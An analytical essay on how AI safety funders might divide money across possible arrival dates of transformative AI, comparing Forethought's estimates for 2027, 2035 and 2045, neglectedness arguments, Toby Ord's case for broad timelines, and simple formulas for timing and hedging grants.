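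### What changes when the question is about money

The degree is a poor test of slow investments, because Levin assumes its benefits end by 2036. That makes sense for a qualification, which matters less as a career goes on. But a research field founded in 2027 might do most of its good after 2036, in the period with the largest share of decision importance and the lowest multiplier.

A funder might have to choose between paying for work that affects decisions before 2029 and paying for a field that affects only decisions after 2036. If each grant suits its period equally well, the field is worth 40 points and the immediate work 15 without multipliers. With Levin's multipliers, the immediate work is worth 45 and the field about 13. The immediate work overtakes the field when leverage before 2029 is about 2.7 times leverage after 2036. Levin's ratio of 9 is well above that, but the funder needs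 to be much more confident in the multipliers than the student does.

Levin similarly distinguishes training from research. A master's degree is fairly flexible because it remains useful if AI doesn't arrive before 2029. Research designed for late arrival is less neglected, and researchers must also guess what AI development will look like by then. A funder should therefore discount a general training programme less readily than a research project that depends on conditions in 2045.

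A student who spends two years studying loses two years of work for good, while a donor who waits two years still has the money. Suppose a gift made in January 2027 helps with all later decisions, and one made in January 2029 misses those before 2029. To make waiting worthwhile, the money would have to grow over those two years by about 77% on Levin's adjusted figures, or 18% on the unadjusted ones. If the recipient needed a year to hire staff, part of the benefit of giving in 2027 would disappear, because many of the decisions before 2029 would have been made by then.

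A funder also has less reason to specialise than an individual does, because it can pay for work on both early and late arrival. Delaney advises people at leading AI companies and in key government posts to concentrate on very early arrival, and high-school students to concentrate on later dates, even if they all agree on when AI is likely to arrive.

### Funders who act on the early case

Coefficient Giving set up its Short Timelines Special Projects team in 2025, under Claire Zabel. According to its 2026 job advertisement *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, the team's mission is to ensure that if money can improve outcomes in an early scenario, it does. Besides making grants, the team may recruit founders, conduct research or work with for-profit companies. It is also looking for projects that could use billions of dollars well. Another Coefficient Giving advertisement, *Research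 Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)*, gives the example of securing computing power for nonprofits before or during a takeoff.

The second advertisement also explains the wager. If AI arrives soon, much of the good that philanthropists can do this decade may have to happen within a small window. This claim is more modest than Greenblatt's. It supports preparing for that window, but it doesn't show that a dollar aimed at 2028 does more good than one aimed at 2035 or 2045, because it covers only this decade.

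Manifund, a platform through which donors fund projects, applies the neglectedness argument to money in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026). The paper responds to Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, in which the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that donors should invest for very high returns and then spend most of their money during a takeoff driven by AI research. Manifund gives the example of a donor whose $1 billion would be half of this year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown to $10 billion, it would be about 1% of that year's funding. Future donors with a combined $100 billion a year to give also hold AI shares, so by then they would be giving $1 trillion a year.

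The growth in share prices cancels out because it multiplies everyone's money by ten. The donor's share of total funding falls because so many new donors arrive. The example also assumes that a donation's value is proportional to that share, the logarithmic rule from Cotton-Barratt's models. Under that rule, giving now is roughly fifty times as good as waiting. If returns diminish more slowly, with η at 0.5, giving now is about twice as good. Giving now and waiting are about equal if η is 0.375, the value Coefficient Giving once used for GiveWell.

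Even if Manifund is right, its example mainly supports giving before the new donors do, whenever AI arrives. It supports favouring early arrival only if AI comes before their money. *we need unhobbled donors* considers that case. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion without saying when it will spend it, and Anthropic's employees cannot easily sell their shares. The post therefore argues that existing donors lose much less by giving too early than by giving too late. That holds if AI arrives before the new money, but a donor who spends everything on that scenario has nothing left if AI comes in 2040.

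A funder who favours early arrival must still decide what to fund. In 2022, Campos thought that national policy would probably do little good before 2030, because governments move slowly, and he preferred work inside AI companies. Manifund's first suggestion for spending large sums quickly is American elections, so that wise leaders are in office during a takeoff. Campos's advice on risk has held up better than his view of policy. He argued that a funder who expects late arrival can wait two years for better founders to start an important organisation, while one who expects early arrival should often back good but imperfect founders now.

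Neither Campos nor Manifund would spend everything on the assumption that AI will arrive early. Campos expected AI fairly soon but still wanted large funders to hedge, for example by supporting safety research in China. Manifund recommends that large donors give away 30–50% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, compared with the 5% that MacAskill suggested in a draft. Manifund's figure would still leave at least half the budget for 2030 and later.

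## The case for funders to favour later arrival

Preventing an AI takeover does more good if the future that follows is worth more. In a January 2026 Forethought note on leverage, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill apply this idea to AI's arrival date. They estimate that a future without a takeover would be worth most if AI arrives around 2035. They doubt that extra money could reduce risk enough in a 2027 scenario to make up for the lower value of the future that follows.

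### The world in 2027, 2035 and 2045

Each scenario's date is when AI research and development becomes fully automated. If this happens by the end of 2027, governments and most industries outside software will have adopted little AI. There will be no binding international agreement on transformative AI, and the US government will not have made a major investment in safety research. The safety community will be fairly rich because of its stakes in AI companies, but Taylor and MacAskill think it probably couldn't spend most of that money well in time. The end of 2027 was almost two years away when they wrote, and is now little more than a year away.

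By the end of 2035, AI at least as capable as today's will have had a decade to spread through the economy. People will have seen some of its effects, which may include better reasoning tools and faster science, but also more propaganda and a greater danger from engineered diseases. Rivals or a government project may have overtaken today's leading companies, possibly after a brief slump in AI. By 2045, the safety community may find few good uses for its savings if the field has become crowded or the most important projects are in China.

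Greenblatt's median for the same milestone is early 2031, which falls between the two earlier scenarios, somewhat closer to the first. Forethought estimates that work to prevent AI takeover has the most leverage if AI arrives in two to ten years, or between 2028 and 2036 counting from January 2026. Within that range, direct work has the most leverage nearer the short end and funding nearer the long end.

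### Why each kind of impact has two terms

In Forethought's rectangle, the height is the chance that humans avoid an AI takeover. The width is the value of the future if they do, on a scale from 0 (the value of a future after a takeover) to 1 (the value of the best achievable future).

Suppose a programme raises the chance of avoiding takeover (the rectangle's height) from 50% to 60%, and the value of a takeover-free future (its width) from 0.2 to 0.3. The rectangle's area grows from 0.10 to 0.18. Takeover impact is the extra height times the old width, or 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Trajectory impact is the new height times the extra width, or 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Together they add up to the gain of 0.08.

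The value of preventing an AI takeover or a dictatorship depends on how likely the other is at a given arrival date. A grant that prevents a takeover achieves little on this measure if a dictator then seizes power, and a law that would have stopped the dictator achieves nothing if AI systems take over first.

### Estimating the value of a future without takeover

Taylor and MacAskill give several reasons why late arrival might lead to a better future. Takeoff would probably be slower, giving institutions more time to respond. Science, philosophy and the design of institutions would have had eight to eighteen more years to progress. Wider use of AI could improve government decisions and help people cooperate, though it could also spread misinformation and help more groups build biological weapons. Taylor and MacAskill only weakly expect wider use to be good on balance.

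They also see reasons why later arrival might be worse. The years just before superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, may carry an unusually high annual risk of war or engineered pandemics, so a longer wait means more exposure to those risks. Authoritarian governments, above all China's, may also gain influence over AI as time passes.

To compare these effects, Forethought assumes that almost all the expected value of the future lies in the chance of reaching a "near-best" one. Civilisation must clear four hurdles in the next century to get there:

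- **Power.** Fewer than twenty people must not gain control of nearly all the world's resources.
- **Catastrophe.** No war, pandemic or similar disaster may cause extinction or do lasting damage to civilisation's prospects.
- **Values.** Enough people with influence must start with values that careful reflection would turn into very good ones.
- **Reflection.** People must not fix their values too early, suppress important ideas or fall for harmful ones, and groups with different values must be able to strike good bargains.

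Each author estimated the chance of clearing each hurdle, assuming no AI takeover and that civilisation has cleared the hurdles listed before it. They had no strong view on how the remaining chance of a near-best future varies with the date, so they set it to 1 throughout. The value of the future is the product of the four chances. The last two rows compare the products calculated from these chances with those Forethought published.

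| Chance of clearing the hurdle | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Reflection | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **Product, recalculated** | **0.210** | **0.275** | **0.157** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.042** |
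| Product, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

A takeover-free future is worth 1.31 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one on Taylor's figures, and 1.56 times as much on MacAskill's. The published ratios, 1.29 and 1.54, differ because they come from rounded products.

Taylor's published product for 2045 contains a larger error. The four chances multiply to 0.157, not 0.14. Correcting this reduces Taylor's ratio of 2035 to 2045 from 1.93 to 1.75, while MacAskill's rises from 1.58 to 1.62. To prefer 2045, a funder would need to achieve 62–75% more risk reduction in 2045 than in 2035, instead of the published 58–93%. The correction doesn't change the order of the dates or the comparison between 2027 and 2035. But it brings 2045 closer to 2027, which is now worth 34% more than 2045 on Taylor's figures, instead of 50%, and nearly the same on MacAskill's.

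MacAskill's products are about a quarter as large as Taylor's, mainly because MacAskill's chances for values are lower. MacAskill gives some weight to the view that only people already sympathetic to utilitarianism, the ethics of doing the most good for everyone impartially, have good enough values to start from. The difference cancels out when each author compares dates. A funder who trusts both equally should average their products for each date, then divide the average for 2035 by the average for 2027. That makes 2035 worth 1.35 times as much as 2027, which is closer to Taylor's ratio because Taylor's products are larger.

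### Which estimates matter most

Forethought names extreme concentration of power as the main reason early arrival lowers the value of the future, but the hurdle of that name accounts for little of the gap. Alone, it would put arrival in 2035 ahead of arrival in 2027 by 5% on Taylor's figures and 8% on MacAskill's. Most of the gap comes from values and reflection. Concentrated power matters there too, because a ruling group of a hundred people would pass the test for power but might include nobody with good values.

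If the chances for values and reflection were the same in 2027 as in 2035, the advantage of 2035 would shrink to 4% on Taylor's estimates and 6% on MacAskill's. The estimates for values and reflection are also the least certain. Taylor describes the numbers for both as guesses whose reasoning is hard to explain, and MacAskill is particularly unsure about reflection.

Taylor and MacAskill also have different reasons for ranking 2045 below 2035, although their final ratios are close (1.75 and 1.62). Taylor lowers the chance of successful reflection from 55% to 40%, while MacAskill hardly changes it. MacAskill lowers the chance of good enough values by almost a third, while Taylor lowers it by about a sixth.

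The advantage of later arrival also depends heavily on treating only near-best futures as valuable. If a future that fails at one of the hurdles is still worth a fifth as much as a near-best one, a takeover-free future is worth more at every date, and the advantage of 2035 over 2027 falls to 14% on Taylor's figures and 8% on MacAskill's. Someone who thinks a free, prosperous but morally imperfect civilisation would be quite a good outcome should therefore give this part of the argument little weight.

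Taylor and MacAskill write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first in their ranking. They initially expected late arrival to give the best futures, because a rapid transition seemed so chaotic, but changed their minds largely because of China. They consider the numbers less important than the conceptual point behind them.

### China's influence

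The case for placing 2045 below 2035 depends heavily on what happens if China takes the lead. Taylor thinks extreme concentration of power would follow about half the time if China gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can dominate everyone else. If the United States gained it, the main danger would be a coup, with a probability of 22% in 2027, 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045.

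| Taylor's inputs | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that China gains a decisive advantage | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance that the US gains one | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Risk of extreme concentration through China | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Risk of extreme concentration through the US | 18.7% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Total risk | 23.7% | 20.5% | 27.5% |

These inputs nearly reproduce Taylor's chances of clearing the power hurdle. With them, the middle date does best because the dangers of an American coup and a Chinese lead are both moderate in 2035. In 2027 most of the risk comes from a coup, and in 2045 most comes from a Chinese lead. In MacAskill's inputs, China's chance of a decisive advantage is smaller, at about 5%, 15% and 30% for the three dates, but grows just as steadily.

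The note gives three reasons why the United States might lose its lead if AI arrives later. Chinese companies would have more time to overtake Western ones, and China would have more time to make its own advanced chips. A late takeoff is also more likely to depend on expanding chip production, and China may be better at expanding industry quickly. One reader objected that the note hardly explained the change, and asked whether it rested on an assumption that American luck would run out. The three reasons answer part of this objection, but they support the direction of the change more than the particular figures of 10%, 30% and 50%.

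AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates in *Why America Wins* that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, and expects similar shares through 2027. The best chips come from Taiwanese factories, which depend on machines that only one company, in the Netherlands, makes. If the United States enforces its export controls poorly, China may produce significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s. Strict enforcement, extended to chipmaking equipment, could delay this until the late 2030s. AI Futures Project agrees that China will be in a strong position if takeoff doesn't happen until the 2030s, and notes that China also has a large advantage in energy.

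China's influence in 2035 therefore depends partly on policy. Anthropic makes a similar point about 2028, describing one scenario in which tighter controls secure a large American lead and another in which weak controls leave China close behind. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the controls it recommends. The AI Futures Project thinks strict enforcement could preserve a strong American lead beyond 2035, which would make Taylor's 30% for that year look high.

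Removing the premise would not help the case for early arrival. Suppose China's chance of a decisive advantage stays at 10%, and the United States gains whatever chance China loses. On Taylor's other figures, the value of a takeover-free future in 2035 rises to about 0.30, which is 1.43 times the 2027 value instead of 1.31. The 2045 value rises only to about 0.19, because its chances for values and reflection are still lower. But Taylor and MacAskill based those chances partly on China too. If they were the same in 2045 as in 2035, the two dates would be worth almost exactly the same. A funder who rejects the premise should therefore move money from 2035 towards 2045, not towards 2027.

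Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* raises a more basic objection to the idea of a decisive advantage. It argues that AI development is a continuous contest in many areas, with no finish line at which one country becomes all-powerful. For the power hurdle, halving every chance of a decisive advantage in Taylor's calculation lowers the ratio of 2035 to 2027 only from 1.31 to about 1.26. The objection could matter more for values, where the analysis also relies on the idea but doesn't show how much.

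A Chinese lead would not necessarily be worse in every respect. MacAskill credits Taylor with suggesting that advanced AI might produce ideas so persuasive and harmful that only a state with tight control over information could keep its people from believing them. That would be a reason to prefer a world led by China. MacAskill still thinks the best ideas are more likely to prevail in an open society.

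### The break-even rule

A funder choosing between the two earlier scenarios can turn these values into a rule for work against takeover. Aim at 2027 if:

risk reduction in 2027 ÷ risk reduction in 2035 > value of the future in 2035 ÷ value of the future in 2027

The right-hand side is about 1.3 on Taylor's figures and a little over 1.5 on MacAskill's. So if a sum of money could reduce takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario, it would have to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do equal good.

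The rule measures risk reduction in percentage points, so it is easier to satisfy when early arrival is more dangerous. Suppose takeover risk is 40% if AI arrives in 2027 and 20% if it arrives in 2035, and a grant would remove a tenth of the risk in either case. The grant removes 4 points in 2027 and 2 in 2035. The ratio is 2, so under the rule the funder should aim the grant at 2027, even though it removes the same fraction of the risk in both cases.

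The rule also treats the two scenarios as equally likely. If a funder considers the 2035 scenario twice as likely, a grant must reduce risk 2.6 to 3.1 times as much in 2027 as in 2035 to justify targeting 2027. If the funder considers 2027 twice as likely, targeting it is justified even if the grant reduces risk only about two-thirds to four-fifths as much as it would in 2035.

Adjusting for the value of the future makes a modest difference compared with some of the other estimates of leverage. Levin's placeholder multipliers are 3 for the years before 2029 and 1 for 2033 to 2036. If they describe only how much work changes the risk, the adjustment reduces the early advantage from 3 to about 2. To favour 2035, funders would therefore also need to believe that money is much less effective when the deadline is close.

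### Why researchers and funders might choose different dates

Forethought thinks researchers and policymakers who already know the field well may satisfy the rule, because they can start work immediately. If AI arrives by 2027, skilled people will probably be scarcer than money. More funding would not produce more experienced researchers by then.

Later arrival gives funders time to start organisations, train researchers and develop new lines of research. It may also let them buy AI labour. Once an AI system can do a particular job, a funder can run as many equally skilled copies as the budget allows, without recruiting each one. This would remove the main limit on turning money into research, provided that people can keep the systems under control. Taylor and MacAskill expect this period of AI labour to last longer if AI arrives late, because takeoff would be slower.

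They acknowledge that late arrival also has disadvantages for a funder. Takeover risk is probably lower, so there is less of it to remove, and other people will have put more money into the problem.

For funders to favour later arrival, the limits on early spending must outweigh the neglectedness argument. At the effective altruism community's past growth rates, its total resources would be about two to six times as large by the end of 2035 as by the end of 2027. Under logarithmic returns, and with equally difficult problems, a dollar would then reduce takeover risk two to six times as much in the 2027 scenario, which is well above the break-even ratio. To favour 2035, the lack of time to use money well would have to make a dollar in the 2027 scenario between about 1.4 and 4.6 times less effective than this calculation suggests. Such a reduction is plausible for the tens of billions of dollars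 that Forethought has in mind, but less obvious for a donor who has found one good project that needs $500,000 now.

The argument from AI labour is also less one-sided than it looks. If a 2028 takeoff includes even a few months when people can safely use AI researchers, a funder with money ready could buy a great deal of work. But others could buy the same labour, whether takeoff is early or late, and AI companies would have far larger budgets and direct access to the systems. Philanthropic money would make the most difference where those companies had little reason to spend their own.

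### Why work on what comes afterwards might favour 2045

In assessing trajectory work, Forethought first considers how likely it is that an AI takeover will be avoided, leaving a future to improve. Taylor and MacAskill think this is more likely if AI arrives later, because more money will have gone into safety and researchers will know more about alignment and security. A slower takeoff would also make it easier to use trusted, weaker AI systems to monitor stronger ones.

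Taylor and MacAskill think the overall risk is lower with late arrival, but they take one opposing argument seriously. Today's systems learn from vast amounts of human writing before developers train them to behave in particular ways, so they already have a detailed grasp of human values. A later method might instead train AI from scratch to win at strategy games such as StarCraft, and teaching such a system to care about human goals could be much harder. Early arrival would probably involve today's methods, which could make takeover less likely.

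They are unsure whether people could improve the future more by working on late scenarios or early ones. Researchers have studied some important dangers in depth for only a few years, including AI-enabled coups and the gradual loss of human influence, so another decade might reveal much better ways to help. But the safety community's close links to today's leading companies make it easier to win attention for unusual concerns, such as the possible sentience of AI systems, and those links may matter less by a later date. Because these effects point in different directions, they base their tentative recommendation of dates such as 2045 on the higher chance of avoiding takeover.

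A better chance of avoiding takeover can give late arrival only a limited advantage. If humans have an 80% chance of avoiding takeover in an early scenario, trajectory work would be only 1.25 times as valuable in a late one, even if the late one were completely safe. If the early chance is 50%, it could be up to twice as valuable. The argument therefore appeals most to people who are pessimistic about early arrival.

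Forethought's own estimates also make 2045 look less attractive for some kinds of trajectory work. A project that reduces the risk of extreme concentration of power by one percentage point is worth more if civilisation is likely to clear the other three hurdles. Taylor and MacAskill both put those chances higher in 2035 than in 2045, which makes the reduction worth about 1.6 times as much in 2035 on Taylor's figures and 1.5 times on MacAskill's. To offset even the smaller difference, the chance of avoiding takeover would have to be 1.5 times as high in 2045 as in 2035, which is impossible if it already exceeds two-thirds in 2035.

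Taylor also estimates that the risk from American coups falls from 22% in 2027 to 7% in 2045, so a funder working on that danger has less risk to remove at the later date. The case for 2045 therefore holds only if money would prevent considerably more harm then, and Taylor and MacAskill leave open whether it would. That is more plausible for projects that take decades, such as building a safety field in China, than for projects to prevent coups in American AI companies.

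This bears on Greenblatt's doubts that trajectory work deserves a large share of all effort and that it has more leverage when AI arrives late. A funder could think the work deserves a large share but still doubt that it has more leverage in late scenarios. On Forethought's figures, that funder's money for preventing coups would go mostly to scenarios where AI arrives near 2035, alongside money for preventing takeover.

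### Whether late scenarios are already neglected

Another argument for favouring later arrival is that other funders may be focusing too much on early arrival. *Propose a debate topic* (Tremlett, 2026) asked EA Forum readers for suggestions, and Ord proposed that effective altruists were giving too little weight to long timelines. He agreed that people should hedge against early arrival, but thought the hedge had become "more of a full-on bet". If he is right, projects that produce results only after many years may be neglected, even though the total spent on safety by 2045 will be large. Much of the later money could not make up for this neglect, because it could not be used to start a research field ten years earlier.

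In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi similarly thinks that people trying to reduce existential risk put too much effort into plans that help only if artificial general intelligence arrives within ten years. That period ends around the mid-2030s, so this view supports projects aimed at 2045 more than it supports Forethought's preferred date for funders.

Neither Ord nor Tsvi measures how the field divides its money, and Ord has since acknowledged that the whole portfolio is hard to see. One of his readers drew the opposite conclusion from the research on problems other than alignment. Much of that research assumes that governments or companies will have years to read the findings and act on them, so it will achieve little if AI arrives soon. The field may talk mostly about early arrival while funding a good deal of work that would be useful only if AI arrives late.

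## The case for spreading money across arrival dates

In *Broad Timelines*, the March 2026 essay that Greenblatt answered, Ord argues that experts have disagreed for so long that everyone should accept a wide range of possible arrival dates. He complains that safety work has become a bet on early arrival, and thinks funders and movement builders should judge the field's whole portfolio of projects against that range, because planning only for the most likely period is risky. He cites a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for when AI will match top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. It gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. On that forecast, someone who prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

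### Hedging and betting

Ord uses "hedging" to mean putting somewhat more effort into early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared then. "Betting" means going so far in that direction that the other dates get too little. Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge more. He thinks the professionals who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly and may have begun to bet. He gives no figure for the point at which hedging becomes betting.

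A funder who wants to do the most expected good spreads money across arrival dates because returns diminish. How far to spread it therefore depends on how quickly good projects for each date run out, as well as on how widely the probability of arrival is spread across dates. This differs from the hedging of a cautious investor, who accepts a lower average return to limit losses.

A funder can favor early arrival in this year's grants and still balance its lifetime spending across arrival dates by giving more to later scenarios in future years. This doesn't work if the later money never comes, or comes too late for projects that had to start now.

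### Projects that take five years or more

Ord's examples of slow projects include founding a research field or an organisation, building a movement, doing foundational research, completing a PhD, making a major career change, rising through a government department and training students. In 2009 he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, and Ord had to ask him what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord chose these successes with hindsight, so they show how much a slow project can achieve but not how often one succeeds.

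Ord's most detailed example is a book. It takes about five years to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for it to come out and then wait at least another year for it to influence people. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have. That figure is slightly too high, because AI could also arrive in the sixth or seventh year, before many readers have acted on what they read.

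In an August 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord compared this 20% loss with the much larger differences between projects. A slow project that would do ten times as much good as the fast alternative would still do eight times as much after the loss. Wiblin, the interviewer, added that even a 50% loss would be small compared with these differences.

However, the deduction leaves out leverage. Ord grants in his essay that safety and governance work is probably more neglected now than it will be later. This multiplies the value of direct work today, and in some cases that multiplier matters more than the risk that a slow project finishes too late. When Wiblin read him Greenblatt's reply, Ord conceded that he had perhaps focused too much on that risk.

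One formula can include both effects. Let q be the chance that AI arrives before the slow project pays off. Let k be the value of the fast project if that happens, as a multiple of its value if AI comes later. If the slow project would do M times as much good as the fast one in the later case, and nothing in the earlier one, then:

- expected value of the fast project = q × k + (1 − q)
- expected value of the slow project = (1 − q) × M

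The slow project is better when M exceeds 1 + k × q ÷ (1 − q). With Ord's 20% for q and no extra leverage (k = 1), it needs to be only 1.25 times as good. If k is 9, the largest ratio implied by Levin's placeholder multipliers, it must be 3.25 times as good, which Ord's tenfold projects easily exceed. With the same k and Greenblatt's five-year probability of 50% for q, it must be ten times as good, so Ord's projects only break even.

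Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for when AI might arrive. In the other half of cases, a faster option would be better.

He suspects that people also abandon slow projects out of fear of regret, which is a worse reason. An author with a finished manuscript when transformative AI arrives would feel foolish, even if writing it had been the right decision. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the EA Forum, describes people who give up projects that might do the most good in 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones that turn out to be worse. Cotton-Barratt thought this fear held people back from preparing for early arrival, but it may discourage people who now expect AI soon from preparing for later arrival.

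### Why a small donor should not copy the ideal portfolio

Ord told 80,000 Hours that a government may need policies for every plausible arrival date, but an individual does not. Someone with an even chance of reaching a senior AI policy post by 2035 should probably keep going, and so should a researcher doing useful work now. Ideally, a few people would check whether the field leaned too far towards one date and redirect people who had equally good options elsewhere. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Wiblin's summary of the interview, says that a person may choose one horizon, but that it is a mistake to treat it as certain and let everyone else make the same bet.

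Ord objected to advice that everyone should do only work that pays off within about a year. Wiblin had not heard anyone go that far, and Ord acknowledged that people who say such things may only want to shift the balance a little.

People specialise because of their skills and position. Small donors also have reason to specialise because their gifts hardly change the value of the next dollar. Suppose the best division of $1 billion is $400 million for early arrival and $600 million for late, but the field currently spends $600 million on early and $400 million on late. A donor with $100,000 should give all of it to late-arrival projects, because splitting it 40/60 to match the ideal would send $40,000 to the side that already has too much. If the field instead spends $300 million on early arrival and $700 million on late, the donor should give everything to early-arrival projects.

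A large funder with its own spending target for each arrival date might respond to the gift by moving $100,000 of its own money the other way, which would leave the overall split unchanged. Small donors can avoid this by choosing projects that the large funder would not have supported.

Donors must also decide whose spending to count. Ord told 80,000 Hours that governments neglect early arrival, and that this neglect is a bigger mistake than any excessive focus on early arrival among his colleagues. A donor who looks only at philanthropic grants might conclude that late arrival is underfunded, but including public spending might reverse that conclusion.

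### What is known about the current split

Nobody appears to have measured how safety money is divided between arrival dates. Ord bases his suspicion partly on seeing many more pleas for work on very short timelines than on long ones, but pleas are a poor guide to where the money goes. Delaney suggests analysing how the safety community divides its effort. A reader of that essay proposed a table with projects as rows, arrival dates as columns and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell. Comparing this table with actual spending would show where good opportunities lack money. In the interview, Ord suggested a catalogue of projects that people would wish someone had started if AI turned out to be 10 or 15 years away.

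Counting grants by their stated aim would give a misleading picture of how money is spread across arrival dates, because many grants are useful at more than one date. Suppose $60 million goes to work aimed at early arrival that would be half as useful if AI came late, and $40 million goes to work that is useful only if AI comes late. By stated aim, early arrival gets 60% of the money. By usefulness, early arrival gets $60 million and late arrival gets $70 million (half of the $60 million, plus the $40 million).

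Michael Dickens, a reader of Ord's essay, accepts the case for broad timelines but disagrees that the field is hedging well against early arrival. He thinks much research on problems other than alignment would achieve little if AI came soon. He also thinks too much effort goes into solving alignment and too little into delaying advanced AI, since the sooner AI arrives, the less likely researchers are to solve alignment in time. He thinks pausing AI development is the best response to early arrival, but he is less sure that a pause is the best aim across all dates.

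Ord and Dickens could both be right. A field can devote most of its effort to early arrival and still have few plans that would work in time. More money for the same plans would then do little to improve the hedge against early arrival, so a donor worried about it should look for different plans to fund.

### Does early work still help if AI comes late?

If work aimed at early arrival keeps most of its value when AI comes late, a funder gives up little by favouring it. Greenblatt expects this of most such work but gives no examples in the reply that Wiblin read out for 80,000 Hours, and how much value lasts probably varies by project. Trained researchers can turn to new problems, while an agreement with one AI company loses much of its value once another takes the lead. Technical work may also go out of date, since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is only about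 nine years old.

Some early work could do harm later. Ord worries that people will dismiss warnings about AI risk if years pass without the changes that safety advocates described. He also thinks advocates have less reason to compromise their values to please current leaders if others may be in charge when AI arrives. Greenblatt agrees that people who focus on early arrival should watch for such harms, but thinks they are usually small.

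Two invented grants of equal size illustrate the effect of transfer. Grant A pays for safety plans at today's leading AI companies, and Grant B founds a research field. The funder's leverage-weighted distribution assigns 40% to early arrival and 60% to late arrival, and each grant's score is a weighted average, calculated as in the earlier examples.

| Grant | If AI comes early (weight 40%) | If AI comes late (weight 60%) | Score |
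|---|---|---|---|
| A, if nothing transfers | 100% | 0% | 0.40 |
| A, if half transfers | 100% | 50% | 0.70 |
| A, if it harms later work | 100% | −20% | 0.28 |
| B | 0% | 100% | 0.60 |

Grant B is better if none of Grant A's value transfers, Grant A is better if half does, and they tie at a third. If the new field also trained people quickly enough to achieve 25% of the possible good in the early scenario, B's score would rise to 0.70, and half of A's value would have to transfer for the grants to tie.

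### Which late-arrival work can wait

A funder may be able to make both grants, one now and the other in a few years. Delaney argues that this favours starting with early arrival because of option value, the benefit of being able to change plans later. People who prepared for early arrival have time to make a new plan if AI turns out to be further away, whereas people who prepared for late arrival don't if AI comes soon. One reader went further and argued that late-arrival work can wait, since delaying it does little harm if AI is far off.

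Suppose the funder can make one of the two grants now and the other in three years, which is too late to help if AI comes early. Let t be the share of A's value that transfers to the late scenario, whether the funder makes the grant now or in three years. Let d be the share of B's value that survives the delay. The two possible orders score:

- A now, B later: 0.4 + 0.6 × (t + d)
- B now, A later: 0.6 × (1 + t)

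Both scores include 0.6 × t, so transfer no longer affects the choice, which depends only on how much of its value B keeps if delayed. A should come first if B keeps more than a third.

B probably wouldn't lose that much from ordinary growth. A research field that grows by 20% a year and starts three years late will be 58% as large at any later date as if it had started on time. It would have to start six years late to be two-thirds smaller. The loss is smaller if the field levels off before AI arrives, as Ord expects growing movements to do eventually.

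The delay reduces a grant's value far more when the work has to be ready for a particular moment. Ord gave 80,000 Hours the example of Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who is looking for fundamentally different alignment methods with stronger guarantees. Governments may one day be willing to delay superintelligence by treaty, and they would have more reason to agree if researchers could show them a credible route to safe AI. Researchers whose first approach fails will need time to try another. If that work starts only when governments are ready to negotiate, they may see a choice between accepting the risk and permanently giving up the benefits of superintelligence, and decide against a delay. Grant B would then lose almost all of its value after three years, so the funder should make it first.

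In the same interview, Ord gives the analogy of a town near a volcano. If experts disagree about whether the volcano will erupt within a year or in ten, the town needs an evacuation plan now. If it can do both, it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, because they take years to complete.

A funder with enough money for both early-arrival and late-arrival grants can make both now, unless something else is scarce, as staff time is at Coefficient Giving. Postponing late-arrival grants frees staff this year, but those grants will take staff time from other grants when they come due. A funder short of staff could start with the most urgent early-arrival grants, then choose the late-arrival projects with the most stages that must be done in sequence.

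## Whether earlier arrival means higher risk and higher leverage

Greenblatt thinks early scenarios give most work more leverage partly because they are riskier. That assumes both that AI is more dangerous if it arrives early and that money does more good where the danger is greater. A funder could agree about the danger and still doubt that money would do more good there. For example, if AI arrived next month, the risk might be very high, but a grant made today could do almost nothing to reduce it.

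### What links an early date to danger

Arrival date and risk are connected partly because both depend on how hard it is to improve AI. If AI is easy to improve, it will be able to automate its own research sooner and will probably improve faster afterward. Forethought adds that AI could speed up its own progress through three feedback loops: writing better software, designing better chips and producing more chips. The faster loops are likely to be automated earlier. A software-driven takeoff could therefore be early and fast, while one that needs new factories would be later and slower.

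In Tom Davidson's model of AI and the economy, described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, the amount of computation needed to train AI that can do all cognitive work can affect both when that AI arrives and how fast takeoff is. Davidson's median estimate was 10^36 operations with the methods of 2020. If the requirement were 10^31, a hundred thousand times smaller, developers would reach it sooner and takeoff would be significantly faster. AI would then have about a 40% chance of going from a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks to all of them in less than a year.

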